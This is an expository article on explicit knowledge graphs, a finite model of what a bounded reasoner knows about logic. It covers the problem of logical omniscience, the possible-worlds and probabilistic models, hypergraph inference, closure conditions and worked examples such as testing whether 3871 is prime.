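# Explicit knowledge graphs as a model of what a bounded reasoner knows about logic

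## Logical omniscience and the idea of an explicit knowledge graph

An explicit knowledge graph is a finite diagram of what a reasoner with limited time and memory knows about logic and mathematics. Its nodes are the statements the reasoner knows, and its edges are the inferences the reasoner has recognised between them. A conclusion the reasoner has not drawn is absent from the graph, even if it follows from statements that are there. The idea belongs to epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, but it differs from the field's standard models. In those models, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows everything that follows from them, including theorems nobody has proved yet. Such reasoners have what philosophers call logical omniscience, meaning that they know every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they know.

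A statement is a sentence in a fixed language, such as "17 is odd". Two sentences count as two statements even when they are logically equivalent. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that shows why one might want to treat equivalent sentences as different statements. King William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. He was therefore in no position to consider the sentence "England can avoid a war with France, and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France", even though it is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France".

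An inference is a step from premises to a conclusion, for example from "every prime above 2 is odd" and "17 is a prime above 2" to "17 is odd". A proof is a finite chain of such steps from accepted starting points. With the further premise that adding 1 to an odd number gives an even number, a second step leads to "18 is even", and the two steps together prove it. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from the set by logic, through chains of any length. It is infinite however small the set is. For example, "it is raining" implies "it is raining or snowing", "it is raining or snowing or hailing", and so on.

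### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

The standard model of knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Its usual modern form starts from possible worlds, each a complete way things could be. In each world, every statement is either true or false, and the laws of logic hold. An agent knows a statement if it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of a person who does not know whether it is raining, and so can rule out neither the rainy worlds nor the dry ones. The person then looks out of the window, sees rain, and rules out the dry worlds.

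The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Logic* gives a small example. Zoe cannot tell two worlds apart. The hen is in the yard in both, but the dog is in the yard in only one. So Zoe knows that the hen is in the yard, but not whether the dog is.

Even here, Zoe knows things she may never have thought about. "The hen or the dog is in the yard" is true in both worlds, so she knows it. She also knows every tautology, meaning every statement that is true whatever the facts are, such as "the dog is in the yard or it is not". She knows even a tautology with 100 independent parts without writing out any combinations of true and false, although checking it that way would take 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which is more than 10³⁰.

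Two principles produce this result. Write K A for "the agent knows that A".

- The distribution axiom: K(A → B) → (K A → K B). An agent who knows an implication and also knows its first half knows its second half.
- The necessitation rule: if A is a theorem of the logic, then K A is a theorem too.

The distribution axiom and the necessitation rule both hold in any possible-worlds model. If "A → B" and A are true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, then B is true in all of them too. A theorem is true in every world, including those the agent considers possible, so by necessitation the agent knows every logical truth. The agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If B follows logically from A, then "A → B" is a theorem and the agent knows it, so an agent that knows A also knows B by distribution.

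1. Then A → B is a theorem.
2. By necessitation, K(A → B) is a theorem.
3. By distribution, K A → K B is a theorem.

So whoever knows A knows B. If B follows from two premises together, the derivation starts from the theorem A₁ → (A₂ → B), and applying distribution twice gives K A₁ → (K A₂ → K B). This works for any finite number of premises.

This derivation does not depend on the length of the proof of B, so it applies equally to a consequence one step away and one a million steps away.

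Dropping either of the two principles would take away something a rational person can do. The distribution axiom describes the ability to go from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" to "the match is off", and an agent without that ability would hardly count as reasoning. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, trace the whole problem to the fact that nearly every long inference consists of steps that are each simple enough for a rational agent. If the agent can take all the simple steps without any effort, it can make the long inferences too. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that a purely qualitative repair, one that permits some kinds of inference and forbids others, cannot work if the agent is to stay rational.

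### The same effect in probability theory

Degrees of belief, unlike knowledge, leave room for doubt about matters such as the weather, but they leave none about logic. Bayesians hold that a rational person's degrees of belief, or credences, obey the axioms of probability. As Dogramaci (2018) states them, every logical truth has probability 1, no proposition has a negative probability, and the probability of "p or q" is the sum of the two probabilities when p and q exclude each other.

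The treatment of consequences follows quickly. Suppose q is a logical consequence of p. Then q is true in exactly two kinds of case: those where p is true, and those where q is true and p is not. The two exclude each other, so

P(q) = P(p) + P(q and not p).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(q) is at least as large as P(p). A person who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them.

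Someone who has not looked up the thousandth decimal digit of π would sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10. But the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of π imply that the digit is 9, so the theory requires probability 1 for 9 and 0 for every other digit, even before the person has done any calculation. Evidence cannot raise a probability that is already 1, so the theory cannot represent anyone learning a theorem.

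The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the problem to the assumption that everything is instantly accessible to the agent. He would like a model without that assumption but is not sure a good one exists, because what a person can access may depend on low-level facts about the mind that follow no simple pattern. He also warns against assuming that people store information as sentences. This warning applies to any graph whose nodes are sentences, at least if the graph is meant to describe the mind, but it is less relevant if the graph only records which statements the agent can use. Others, including the logician Haim Gaifman, have worked on weaker notions of probability for reasoners with limited deductive ability.

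### Tic-tac-toe, chess and factoring

Artemov and Kuznets use games to show that assuming logical omniscience overstates knowledge very unevenly. A model that overstated everyone's knowledge by about the same amount might still be useful for comparisons.

Tic-tac-toe and chess are both finite games without chance in which both players see the whole board. In any such game at least one player has a strategy that never loses, and that strategy follows from the rules alone. A logically omniscient player who knows the rules therefore knows the strategy for both games. Many people have learned how never to lose at tic-tac-toe, because it has few positions and the strategy is easy to remember. But in 2014 Artemov and Kuznets described a non-losing strategy for chess as out of reach for both humans and computers. Hintikka's model does not represent this difference between the two games.

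Tic-tac-toe alone is a problem for Hintikka's original framework, which cannot describe an adult who knows the rules and still loses. Such losses do happen, and Artemov and Kuznets see no explanation except that the player failed to draw a consequence of what he or she knows.

Their other standard case is factoring the product of two very large primes. Multiplying 101 by 103 on paper takes a minute and gives 10,403. Finding the prime factors of 10,403 by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on is slower but still manageable, because the 26th prime, 101, divides it. With two primes of 300 digits each, schoolbook multiplication takes about 90,000 products of single digits, while trial division would have to try the primes up to a 300-digit number. There are better methods, but Artemov and Kuznets still count the task as one that nobody can carry out.

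The possible-worlds model does not distinguish between multiplying p by q and factoring N. The equation p × q = N is true in every world where arithmetic holds, so the agent knows it, whichever side the agent started from. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that people analysing a system's security may need to reason about an adversary who cannot factor a large number, and who therefore cannot be logically omniscient.

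The model has no measure of effort. Computability theory also ignores effort, treating two problems as equally solvable if some procedure eventually settles each of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory*, complexity theory exists largely to compare such problems by how hard they are in practice. Artemov and Kuznets want epistemic logic to borrow from complexity theory.

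### Omniscience as an idealisation

Defenders of the standard model reply that every science idealises. Yap develops this reply in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, treating epistemic logic as descriptive and comparing its models to the idealised models of the natural sciences. The reply is good enough in many applications. For example, the inferences a player can draw from seeing one card are short, so assuming that the player makes them all does no harm. Halpern and Pucella accept that omniscience is not always an issue, and that possible-worlds logics have proved useful in distributed computing and game theory.

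Hintikka justified his rules differently. He saw from the start that a person can know p and fail to notice that p entails q, but he held that the rules were still correct because they describe which positions an agent can defend. Suppose you say that you know p and do not know whether q, and someone then shows you, by an argument you would accept, that q follows from p. It would then be irrational, or in his word "indefensible", to keep saying that you do not know whether q.

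Jago argues that this justification is either false or empty. Almost anyone accepts, with little or no argument, that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, yet Hintikka's logic does not make this something everyone knows, because it is not a truth of logic. So an argument that the agent would accept is not enough for knowledge in the logic. It is not necessary either, because some entailments involve sentences too long for anyone to parse, and others need proof steps that an intuitionist, a logician who rejects some of the classical rules, would refuse. If the definition is changed to require only that a proof exist, whether or not the agent would accept it, it fits the logic exactly but no longer justifies anything. The agent's position is then indefensible simply because q is provable from p, which does not explain why provability should have any bearing on what the agent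 knows.

On a more modest reading, the logic describes implicit knowledge, the information available to an agent in principle, rather than ordinary knowledge. The factors of a large number, for example, are implicit in the number whether or not anyone can extract them. This notion is coherent and useful, but it leaves open what the agent can act on now, which is usually what we want to know about a chess player or a codebreaker.

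Stalnaker objects to the idealisation defence in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). He argues that computation and information processing make no sense as activities of a deductively omniscient agent, because such an agent would have no reason to do a sum. A physicist who ignores friction can predict quite well how a puck slides on ice, but cannot use the same model to design brakes. Similarly, omniscience is a fair simplification when reasoning is a minor part of what is being modelled. But it removes what needs explaining when the question is why people calculate, why some answers take more work than others, or what mathematicians learned from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

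### A graph of what the agent has in hand

An explicit knowledge graph records what an agent knows and is extended as the agent reasons. Suppose a student knows two statements, "101 × 103 = 10,403" and "a product of two whole numbers above 1 is not prime". If the student has put them together, the graph also contains "10,403 is not prime", with an inference leading to it from the other two. The graph of a classmate who knows the same two statements but has not yet connected them lacks that conclusion. In a possible-worlds model, the two students know the same things. Listing what an agent knows is an old idea, and Halpern and Pucella cite versions by Eberle (1974), Moore and Hendrix (1979) and Konolige (1986) in which knowledge is simply a set of sentences. Artemov and Kuznets object that using a bare list removes the agent's rationality along with its omniscience, because an agent can have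 A and "if A then B" on the list and no way to derive B. The edges of a graph partly answer this objection because they record which steps the agent has recognised. They do not determine which step comes next or how long it takes, so the model also needs an account of how the graph grows.

The name "explicit knowledge graph" comes from *Sketch Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals*, a short, informal post on the web forum LessWrong by a writer who uses the pseudonym DragonGod. DragonGod calls the post a rough sketch. It discusses logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be the case if some logical or mathematical statement had a different truth value. In a graph of all of arithmetic, changing "2 + 2 = 4" to "2 + 2 = 5" would disturb almost every other statement about addition. DragonGod proposes drawing only the part that the agent explicitly knows, and letting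 the agent suppose things whose truth it has not yet settled. DragonGod uses the graph as an aid to intuition and says the argument does not depend on it. The post draws much of its method from older work. The lists of sentences come from epistemic logic, and the practice of changing one node and tracing the effects comes from the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bunthut (2020), in *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, also modelled a graph of propositions and inferences on causal graphs, and described the result as not yet workable.

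## The parts of the graph and how it differs from deductive closure

A formal system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic together with the rules of logic, determines which statements follow from which. Its full derivation graph has a node for every statement of the language, true or false, and an edge from a finite set of premises P to a conclusion c whenever c follows from P, whether or not anyone has noticed that it does. DragonGod's sketch starts from a simpler version, in which each edge leads from one sentence to one other sentence and the axioms are the children of a root node that stands for unconditional truth.

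An edge of the full graph may stand for a derivation of any length, so every theorem is a single edge away from the axioms it depends on. Distance in the full graph therefore doesn't indicate difficulty. If each edge had to be a single application of one rule, longer proofs would be longer paths, but people often make in one step an inference that a formal system splits into dozens.

An explicit knowledge graph is a finite part of the full graph. It has three components:

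- S, a finite set of statements, which are the nodes.
- B, the accepted starting points. These are the statements in S that the agent accepts without inferring them from anything else in the graph, such as axioms, definitions or a fact from a textbook.
- H, a finite set of held inferences. Each is a pair (P, c), where the premises P are a finite set of statements in S and the conclusion c is one statement in S.

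Each node also has a mark, "known" or "only considered". Suppose for now that the agent makes no mistakes. Then its starting points are true, each held inference is an edge of the full graph, and the agent marks a statement as known only if it is a starting point or the agent has derived it from starting points through held inferences.

The closest precedent, from computer science, is a reasoning program that Johnson and Shapiro (2000) describe in *Formalizing a Deductively Open Belief Space*. Its state contains every hypothesis ever entered, every statement ever derived, and a record of the derivations already made. The record pairs each derived statement with the statements it was derived from in a single application of a rule, so it corresponds to H. They took this approach because theories of belief revision usually assume a deductively closed set of beliefs, which no program can store.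 Even if one counts logically equivalent statements only once, n basic statements yield 2 to the power 2ⁿ different statements, or about 4.3 billion for n = 5.

### Known and only considered

The graph needs two marks because an agent can know that one statement follows from another without knowing either statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, then every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, because subtracting 3 leaves an even number above 2. Mathematicians recognised this inference long before anyone had proved either statement. Their graphs then contained both statements and the inference between them, but neither statement was marked as known. Without the second mark, for known statements, we would have to leave out the inference or count both conjectures as knowledge.

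Johnson and Shapiro make a similar distinction between what their program stores and what it currently believes. The program keeps statements it no longer believes, along with their derivations, so that it doesn't have to repeat the derivations if it believes the statements again.

An agent can fail to know a statement even when it has considered the statement and the statement follows from what it knows. Kubono and Tojo (2025) give an example in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*. Two students sit a geometry exam that asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned all the facts that the proof uses, but one of them gets stuck halfway because he or she does not think of the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. This is a counterexample to the awareness logic of Ronald Fagin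 and Joseph Halpern, which defines explicit knowledge roughly as the statements that the agent has considered and that follow from the rest of its knowledge. By that definition the stuck student knows that the angle is 30 degrees, because the exam question has brought the statement to mind and it follows from what the student has learned.

In the stuck student's graph, "the angle is 30 degrees" is only considered, because no chain of held inferences leads to it. Kubono and Tojo instead repair the definition by keeping possible worlds but treating two worlds as indistinguishable to the student if they differ only in matters the student is not thinking of. The student then cannot rule out a world where the angle has some other size. This works for facts that have slipped someone's mind. Kubono and Tojo deliberately leave aside the chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate because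 there are too many moves to search. A graph can represent both cases, since in each the agent lacks some of the inferences that lead to the answer.

### Inferences with several premises

Most inferences need more than one premise, and plain arrows cannot show which premises are needed together. An agent might infer "91 is not prime" from "7 × 13 = 91" and "a product of two whole numbers above 1 is not prime". It might also infer it from "91 is missing from this table" and "this table lists every prime below 100". With plain arrows, these two inferences become four arrows into one node. The drawing does not show that the multiplication and the rule about products are each useless without the other, or that the agent could stop trusting the table and still keep the conclusion. Bunthut ran into this problem when trying to copy the method of causal graphs, because several arrows into a node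 could mean either that all the premises are needed or that any one of them is enough.

One solution is to let a single edge start from several nodes, as the pairs (P, c) do. This structure is called a directed hypergraph. In *Hydras* (2015), an edge has the form u, v → w, and a procedure called forward chaining finds the reachable nodes. It marks the starting nodes, then marks w whenever u and v are both marked, and continues until nothing changes. In the general definition, given in Allamigeon's *On the complexity of strongly connected components in directed hypergraphs* (2011), a node v is reachable from u if v is u, or if some edge leads to v and all the nodes it starts from are reachable from u. This matches reasoning with rules of the form "if p and q, then r", which logicians call Horn formulas.

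On a path in an ordinary graph, every node leads to the end of the path. In a hypergraph, as Allamigeon points out, reaching a node can depend on other nodes that do not lead to it by themselves. For example, the proof that 91 is not prime needs "7 × 13 = 91", but that equation does not establish the conclusion without the rule about products.

Another solution keeps ordinary arrows and adds a second kind of node for inferences. Each premise has an arrow to the inference node, which has one arrow to the conclusion. An inference needs all of its premises, but any one of the inferences pointing to a statement is enough to derive it. In the example, "91 is not prime" would have two incoming arrows, one from each inference. This graph contains the same information as the hypergraph, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

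One could also join the premises into a single statement with "and", but this works only if the agent keeps them joined from the start, because getting from "p" and "q" to "p and q" is itself an inference with two premises. Donald Hobson has rewritten propositional logic along these lines.

### Hobson's proposition graph

Hobson (2019), in *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs, Part 1*, replaces the usual rules of inference with rules for swapping one expression for an equivalent one. The symbol ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true and ⊥ for one that is always false, while ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". There are ten rules, in which A, B and C can be any expressions:

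1. Two negations cancel out: A ≡ ¬¬A.
2. The two sides of an "and" can change places: A ∧ B ≡ B ∧ A.
3. Brackets in a chain of "and"s can move: (A ∧ B) ∧ C ≡ A ∧ (B ∧ C).
4. Denying both A and B is the same as denying "A or B": ¬A ∧ ¬B ≡ ¬(A ∨ B).
5. Joining ⊤ to a statement with "and" changes nothing: A ∧ ⊤ ≡ A.
6. A statement or its negation always holds: ¬A ∨ A ≡ ⊤.
7. The always-false statement is the negation of the always-true one: ⊥ ≡ ¬⊤.
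8. An "and" spreads over an "or": A ∧ (B ∨ C) ≡ (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C).
9. Joining ⊥ to a statement with "and" gives ⊥: ⊥ ∧ A ≡ ⊥.
10. Repeating a statement adds nothing: A ≡ A ∧ A.

Every statement is a node, and an edge joins two statements if a single use of a rule turns one into the other. A rule can be applied in either direction, to a whole statement or to any part of it. A proof of a statement is a path between that statement and ⊤.

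For example, here is a proof of "p or not p". Rule 6 does not apply immediately because it has the two halves in the other order, and no rule swaps the two sides of an "or". The proof has to turn the "or" into an "and", swap the sides there, and turn it back:

| Statement | Rule used to reach it |
|---|---|
| p ∨ ¬p | (start) |
| ¬¬(p ∨ ¬p) | 1 |
| ¬(¬p ∧ ¬¬p) | 4 |
| ¬(¬¬p ∧ ¬p) | 2 |
| ¬¬(¬p ∨ p) | 4 |
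| ¬p ∨ p | 1 |
| ⊤ | 6 |

Ordinary inferences lose information, since the premises that led to "18 is even" can't be recovered from it. Hobson avoids the loss by keeping the premises. "If A then B" is short for ¬A ∨ B, and ten uses of the rules turn A ∧ (¬A ∨ B) into A ∧ B. This is modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", except that A stays in the statement.

To translate a whole textbook proof, one starts from ⊤ and builds a conjunction of all the lines proved so far. Rule 5 adds a ⊤, which other rules turn into a new axiom. Rule 10 copies a line before modus ponens uses it. At the end, one copies the conclusion and reduces the rest of the conjunction to ⊤ by running the earlier steps backwards. Rule 5 then deletes that ⊤.

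Hobson reduces one of the three standard axioms of propositional logic to ⊤, and suggests adding the other two as extra rules if they turn out not to be provable. The extra rules are unnecessary because the ten rules yield the standard laws of Boolean algebra, which are enough to reduce any tautology to ⊤.

All tautologies therefore lie in one connected region of the graph, all contradictions lie in another, and no path joins two statements that are not equivalent. The introduction to Hobson's series, *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, compares proving a theorem to finding a way through an infinitely large maze.

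This format is awkward for recording what a person knows. Someone who knows forty separate facts would have to be at a node that joins all forty with "and", and would move to a different node on learning another. Most people go from "17 is odd" and "if 17 is odd, then 18 is even" to "18 is even" in one step, but in this format it takes a walk of at least ten edges. Bunthut uses the format for logical counterfactuals, where it is more useful. For recording knowledge, edges with several premises are closer to the steps that people recognise.

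### Cycles

Causal graphs have no cycles because nothing is its own cause, but inferences can lead back to where they started. Every edge in Hobson's graph works in both directions, so p leads to ¬¬p and back again. DragonGod suspected that graphs of logical systems contain cycles but had not investigated.

In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) determined which of 4,694 short equations, or laws, imply which others. The laws concern a single operation ◇ that combines two things into one, and a law implies another if every operation that obeys it also obeys the other. Consider the laws x ◇ y = z ◇ w and x ◇ x = y ◇ z, each holding for all values of the letters. The first implies the second, which is a special case of it. The second also implies the first, because it makes both x ◇ y and z ◇ w equal to x ◇ x, and so to each other. An agent that recognises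 both inferences has a cycle in its graph.

Of the 22,033,636 ordered pairs of laws, 8,178,279 are true implications. About 30 percent of those hold in both directions, according to *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026). This figure overstates how widespread the cycles are. Bolan and colleagues found that 1,496 of the laws are equivalent to x = y, which holds only if there is only one element. Those laws account for about nine tenths of the two-way implications.

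When an edge can have several premises, the statements in a cycle need not be equivalent. For example, "n is even" and "n is prime" together imply "n = 2", and "n = 2" implies "n is even". These inferences form a cycle, but "n is even" does not imply "n = 2" by itself.

If an agent could count a statement as known whenever an inference it holds leads there from other statements marked as known, two equivalent conjectures could support each other in a cycle, with no proof of either. The support for a known statement therefore has to trace back to accepted starting points.

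### Recorded and reachable

"Known" can mean two things in such a graph. On the recorded reading, an agent knows exactly the statements it has marked as known. On the reachable reading, it knows every statement that it could get to from its starting points by following inferences it already holds. Forward chaining computes the reachable statements in rounds:

- R₀ = B, the accepted starting points.
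- Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ together with every c for which H contains some (P, c) with all of P in Rᵢ.

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing. Each earlier round adds at least one statement of S, so there are no more rounds than statements. Two conjectures that imply each other are never added, because each would need the other to be added first. The procedure is also fast, since Allamigeon cites an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the hypergraph.

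The two readings can differ when an agent learns an implication before its premise. Suppose that on Monday a student notices, without doing the multiplication, that if 7 × 143 = 1001, then 1001 is not prime. On Thursday she multiplies 7 by 143 for another purpose, gets 1001, and does not think of Monday's implication. "1001 is not prime" is now reachable in her graph, but she has not recorded it as known.

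In the Equational Theories Project, the explicit graph is much smaller than its deductive closure. The team wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and listing every implication as a separate theorem would have taken impossibly long to process. So they proved only 10,657 of the true implications directly. Separate programs derive the rest by chaining implications together and by using a symmetry that reverses the order of the operands of ◇ in both laws. These programs derive more than 750 implications for each one proved directly.

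For an agent without errors, every recorded statement is reachable and every reachable statement is in the deductive closure of B. The reachable set is still much smaller than the closure. The reachable set is always finite, because held inferences never lead outside S. The closure uses every edge of the full derivation graph, including those the agent has never noticed.

Logicians have drawn similar distinctions for belief. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, quotes Hector Levesque's definition of an explicit belief as one "actively held to be true by an agent". An implicit belief follows from what the agent believes. In Lorini's own logic, explicit beliefs are stored in a belief base, and implicit beliefs are true in every possible situation that fits the base, so implicit belief is still closed under logical consequence. *An Awareness Epistemic Framework for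 Belief, Argumentation and Their Dynamics* (2021) uses a notion closer to reachability, in which a belief must be supported by a deductive argument whose premises the agent already believes. An explicit basic belief is then the extreme case, where the argument goes from a statement to itself.

*A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents* (Gutsche, 2026) keeps Lorini's belief base but gives each agent its own closure function, which takes a set of statements and returns everything that agent can infer from it. The function must meet three conditions: the output contains the input, applying the function a second time adds nothing, and adding statements to the input never removes any from the output. Reachability along a fixed set of held inferences meets all three, so it is a closure function in Gutsche's sense.

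One of Gutsche's examples shows how little such a function may deliver. Alice finds a restaurant cheap, and she believes that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She thinks that Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap, but she has learned from experience that she finds expensive whatever he finds cheap. These four beliefs are jointly inconsistent. But if she only asks how Bob would classify the restaurant, she concludes only "Bob finds it cheap". In graph terms, she lacks the inference from that to "I find it expensive".

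Gutsche also proved that possible-worlds models can represent exactly those agents whose deductive abilities are complete. An ordinary possible-worlds model therefore cannot represent the limited reasoning of Alice, or of any other agent that cannot reach every statement in its deductive closure.

### The six closure conditions

Kubyshkina and Petrolo note that recent work treats logical omniscience as a family of closure principles, though it is often stated as one property. Artemov and Kuznets list six such principles from *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a book by Fagin and others. A very small graph violates all six. Its agent knows "17 is odd" and "if 17 is odd, then 18 is even" as starting points. The graph contains no inferences, so the recorded and the reachable statements are the same two.

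| Condition | What it requires | What the agent should know but does not |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of valid formulas | The agent knows every logical truth | "17 is odd or 17 is not odd" |
| Closure under logical implication | If B is derivable from A, whoever knows A knows B | "17 is odd or 19 is odd" |
| Closure under logical equivalence | If A and B are derivable from each other, whoever knows A knows B | "It is not the case that 17 is not odd" |
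| Closure under valid implication | If "if A then B" is a logical truth, whoever knows A knows B | "17 is odd or 19 is odd" |
| Closure under material implication | Whoever knows A and "if A then B" knows B | "18 is even" |
| Closure under conjunction | Whoever knows A and knows B knows "A and B" | "17 is odd, and if 17 is odd, then 18 is even" |

Closure under logical implication and closure under valid implication share a counterexample because they amount to the same thing in classical propositional logic.

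Halpern and Pucella show that if knowledge is simply a list of sentences, as in the recorded reading, then for any finite set of sentences there is a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. Knowing some statements therefore never guarantees knowing others.

Suppose the agent now holds the inference from its two statements to "18 is even", but has not yet marked the conclusion as known. Closure under material implication still fails on the recorded reading, but it now holds on the reachable reading, because this graph has no other pair of the form "A" and "if A then B". In every graph, the reachable reading guarantees a narrower property: if the agent knows all the premises of an inference it holds, it knows the conclusion.

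The other five conditions fail in every finite graph with at least one known statement, on both readings. There are infinitely many logical truths. Any statement A has infinitely many consequences and equivalents, such as ¬¬A and ¬¬¬¬A, and closure under conjunction leads from A to "A and A", then to "A and A, and A", without end. This argument depends on counting equivalent sentences as different statements. Only closure under material implication can hold in a finite graph, because inferring B from A and "if A then B" never produces a statement longer than those the agent began with.

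Artemov and Kuznets would consider some of these failures more serious than others. They think the conditions on material implication and conjunction describe basic rationality, because meeting each one takes a single simple step, while meeting the other four can take long derivations.

A compromise is to impose the conditions only on statements already in the graph. An agent that knows A and B, and has considered "A and B", would then have to know "A and B". This takes one step per statement, and the graph stays finite.

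The same restriction does not make closure under equivalence easy. The Equational Theories Project includes the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), which is equivalent to x = y. Every known proof of this equivalence began with a computer search, although the team later reworked one so that people could follow it. An agent could have both laws in its graph for years without discovering that they are equivalent. It is therefore reasonable to require the single-step conditions for statements an agent has considered, but not the other four.

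### The graph for 3871

Suppose an agent wants to know whether 3871 is prime. It has noticed that the number ends in 1, so neither 2 nor 5 divides it, and that its digits sum to 19, so 3 does not divide it. It also knows that if 3871 is composite, it has a prime factor of at most 61. Two factors above the square root of 3871, which is about 62.2, would have too large a product, and 61 is the largest prime below that root. The agent also accepts the ordinary axioms of arithmetic.

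The agent has considered the statement "3871 is composite" without settling it. It has also recognised that 3871, if composite, would have a prime factor between 7 and 61, because a composite 3871 would have a prime factor of at most 61 and the agent has excluded 2, 3 and 5. This is one held inference with five premises. The agent knows four of them but not "3871 is composite", so the conclusion is not reachable.

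| Statement | In the agent's graph | In the deductive closure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 does not divide 3871 | Known | Yes |
| 3 does not divide 3871 | Known | Yes |
| 5 does not divide 3871 | Known | Yes |
| A composite number of this size has a prime factor of at most 61 | Known | Yes |
| 3871 is composite | Only considered | Yes |
| 3871 has a prime factor from 7 to 61 | Only considered | Yes |
| 3871 = 7 × 553 | Absent | Yes |
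| 3871 = 7 × 7 × 79 | Absent | Yes |

The deductive closure contains the factorisation 3871 = 7 × 553 because it follows from the axioms of arithmetic. The agent has yet to try the fifteen primes from 7 to 61, the first of which divides 3871. Until it does that division, it can still adopt the hypothesis that 3871 is prime, because nothing it has recorded or could reach through the inferences it holds rules this out.

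## Nodes: which statements an agent explicitly knows

The agent that wonders whether 3871 is prime has not yet divided it by 7. The division takes a few seconds on paper and less than a millionth of a second on a computer. One might say that an agent already knows a fact that is this easy to get. DragonGod's definition of explicit knowledge allows this. An agent knows a thing explicitly if it has a description of the thing and can turn that description into the thing itself with negligible computation.

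For a number, "the thing itself" is its numeral in some standard notation. "7 × 13" and "the 24th prime plus 2" both describe 91. Many adults explicitly know what 7 × 13 is because they can multiply it in their heads, but few explicitly know what the 24th prime plus 2 is, because they would have to count primes up to 89. For a statement, the thing itself is its truth value, so an agent explicitly knows a statement if it can work out with negligible effort that it is true. DragonGod does not count a fact that takes more work as part of the agent's knowledge until the agent has done that work.

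### How much work is negligible

The definition needs a budget. If the budget is two seconds of mental arithmetic, most people do not know that 3871 is composite, so they can still adopt the hypothesis that it is prime. With a budget of one minute, they would know it is composite and could no longer adopt that hypothesis. A computer knows it is composite with either budget.

*Knowledge on a Budget* (2026) links each piece of evidence to resources that are enough to obtain it in a given state, so what an agent can justify depends on its budget. A second budget limits an opponent's search for counterexamples, where the opponent may be another agent or nature. An explicit knowledge graph needs only the agent's budget, which has to cover all the work from the recorded statements to the answer. If every step had a fresh budget, the agent could become omniscient again by chaining easy steps.

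Any particular budget is somewhat arbitrary. Rossi (2025), in *Modelling the epistemic states of non-ideal agents*, finds the same vagueness in being "in a position to know" something, which roughly means being able to find it out from where one is. You are in a position to know the colour of the walls around you, but not the colour of the walls in a distant building you have no information about. The room next door is a borderline case.

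### Statements nobody has asked about

A statement can be easy to work out without being in the graph. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares two facts. You have probably come across the fact that 91 is composite, but you may need a moment to remember it. You have probably never come across the fact that 83,190 is composite, but you would agree at once if asked. It is just as easy to see that each of the 90,000 six-digit numbers ending in 0 is composite. If being easy to work out were enough, the graph of anyone who knows about multiples of ten would contain all 90,000 of these statements, nearly all of which the person has never thought of.

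An example from Stalnaker, which Aaronson also discusses, is harder to deal with. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, for example by rewriting the product as (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. The same people may be stuck when asked for the prime factors of 1591, since trying the primes in order takes twelve divisions. Yet the equation they can confirm gives those factors. If being able to confirm the equation quickly counted as knowing it, these people would already have known the factors.

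The model can avoid this result by counting a statement as explicitly known only if it is already in the agent's graph and the agent has either marked it as known or could confirm it within the budget. The equation 43 × 37 = 1591 is not in the graph until someone mentions it. Asking the agent whether the equation is true adds it to the graph, but also gives away the factors of 1591. What an agent explicitly knows can therefore depend on which questions it has heard.

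### Known primes

Aaronson's main example concerns a number too long for anyone to read. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. There is always a larger prime, so one could try to beat the record with "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1". This phrase picks out exactly one number, which is prime by definition. A program that tests one candidate after another is certain to find that number, but nobody would accept the phrase as a new record.

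Aaronson points out that if someone proved 2^k − 1 prime for some enormous k, most mathematicians would call it a known prime even if the Earth could not hold all its digits. So the record prime does not need to have its digits printed to count as known. DragonGod's definition is too strict for a prime as large as Aaronson's, because no agent could ever produce the numeral.

Aaronson answers that we have an efficient algorithm for one description and not for the other. Given k, a program can write out 2^k − 1 in binary as k ones in a row, so the number of steps is proportional to the number of digits. In 2011 nobody had a similarly fast algorithm that was guaranteed to find the next prime after 2^k − 1. Primes of this size are about 30 million apart on average, but some gaps are much longer, and mathematicians could not prove a small enough limit on them. Under Cramér's conjecture, which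 was unproved when Aaronson wrote, the gap between two neighbouring primes with n digits is never more than about n², which would be a small enough limit.

Aaronson accepts that a proof of Cramér's conjecture would make "the first prime larger than 2^k − 1" a known prime by his criterion. That conclusion is hard to believe, because the proof would not reveal a single digit of the number. Someone would still have to test a very large number of candidates, each 13 million digits long, to find it. The prime would remain unknown by DragonGod's test, which is based on the amount of computation required.

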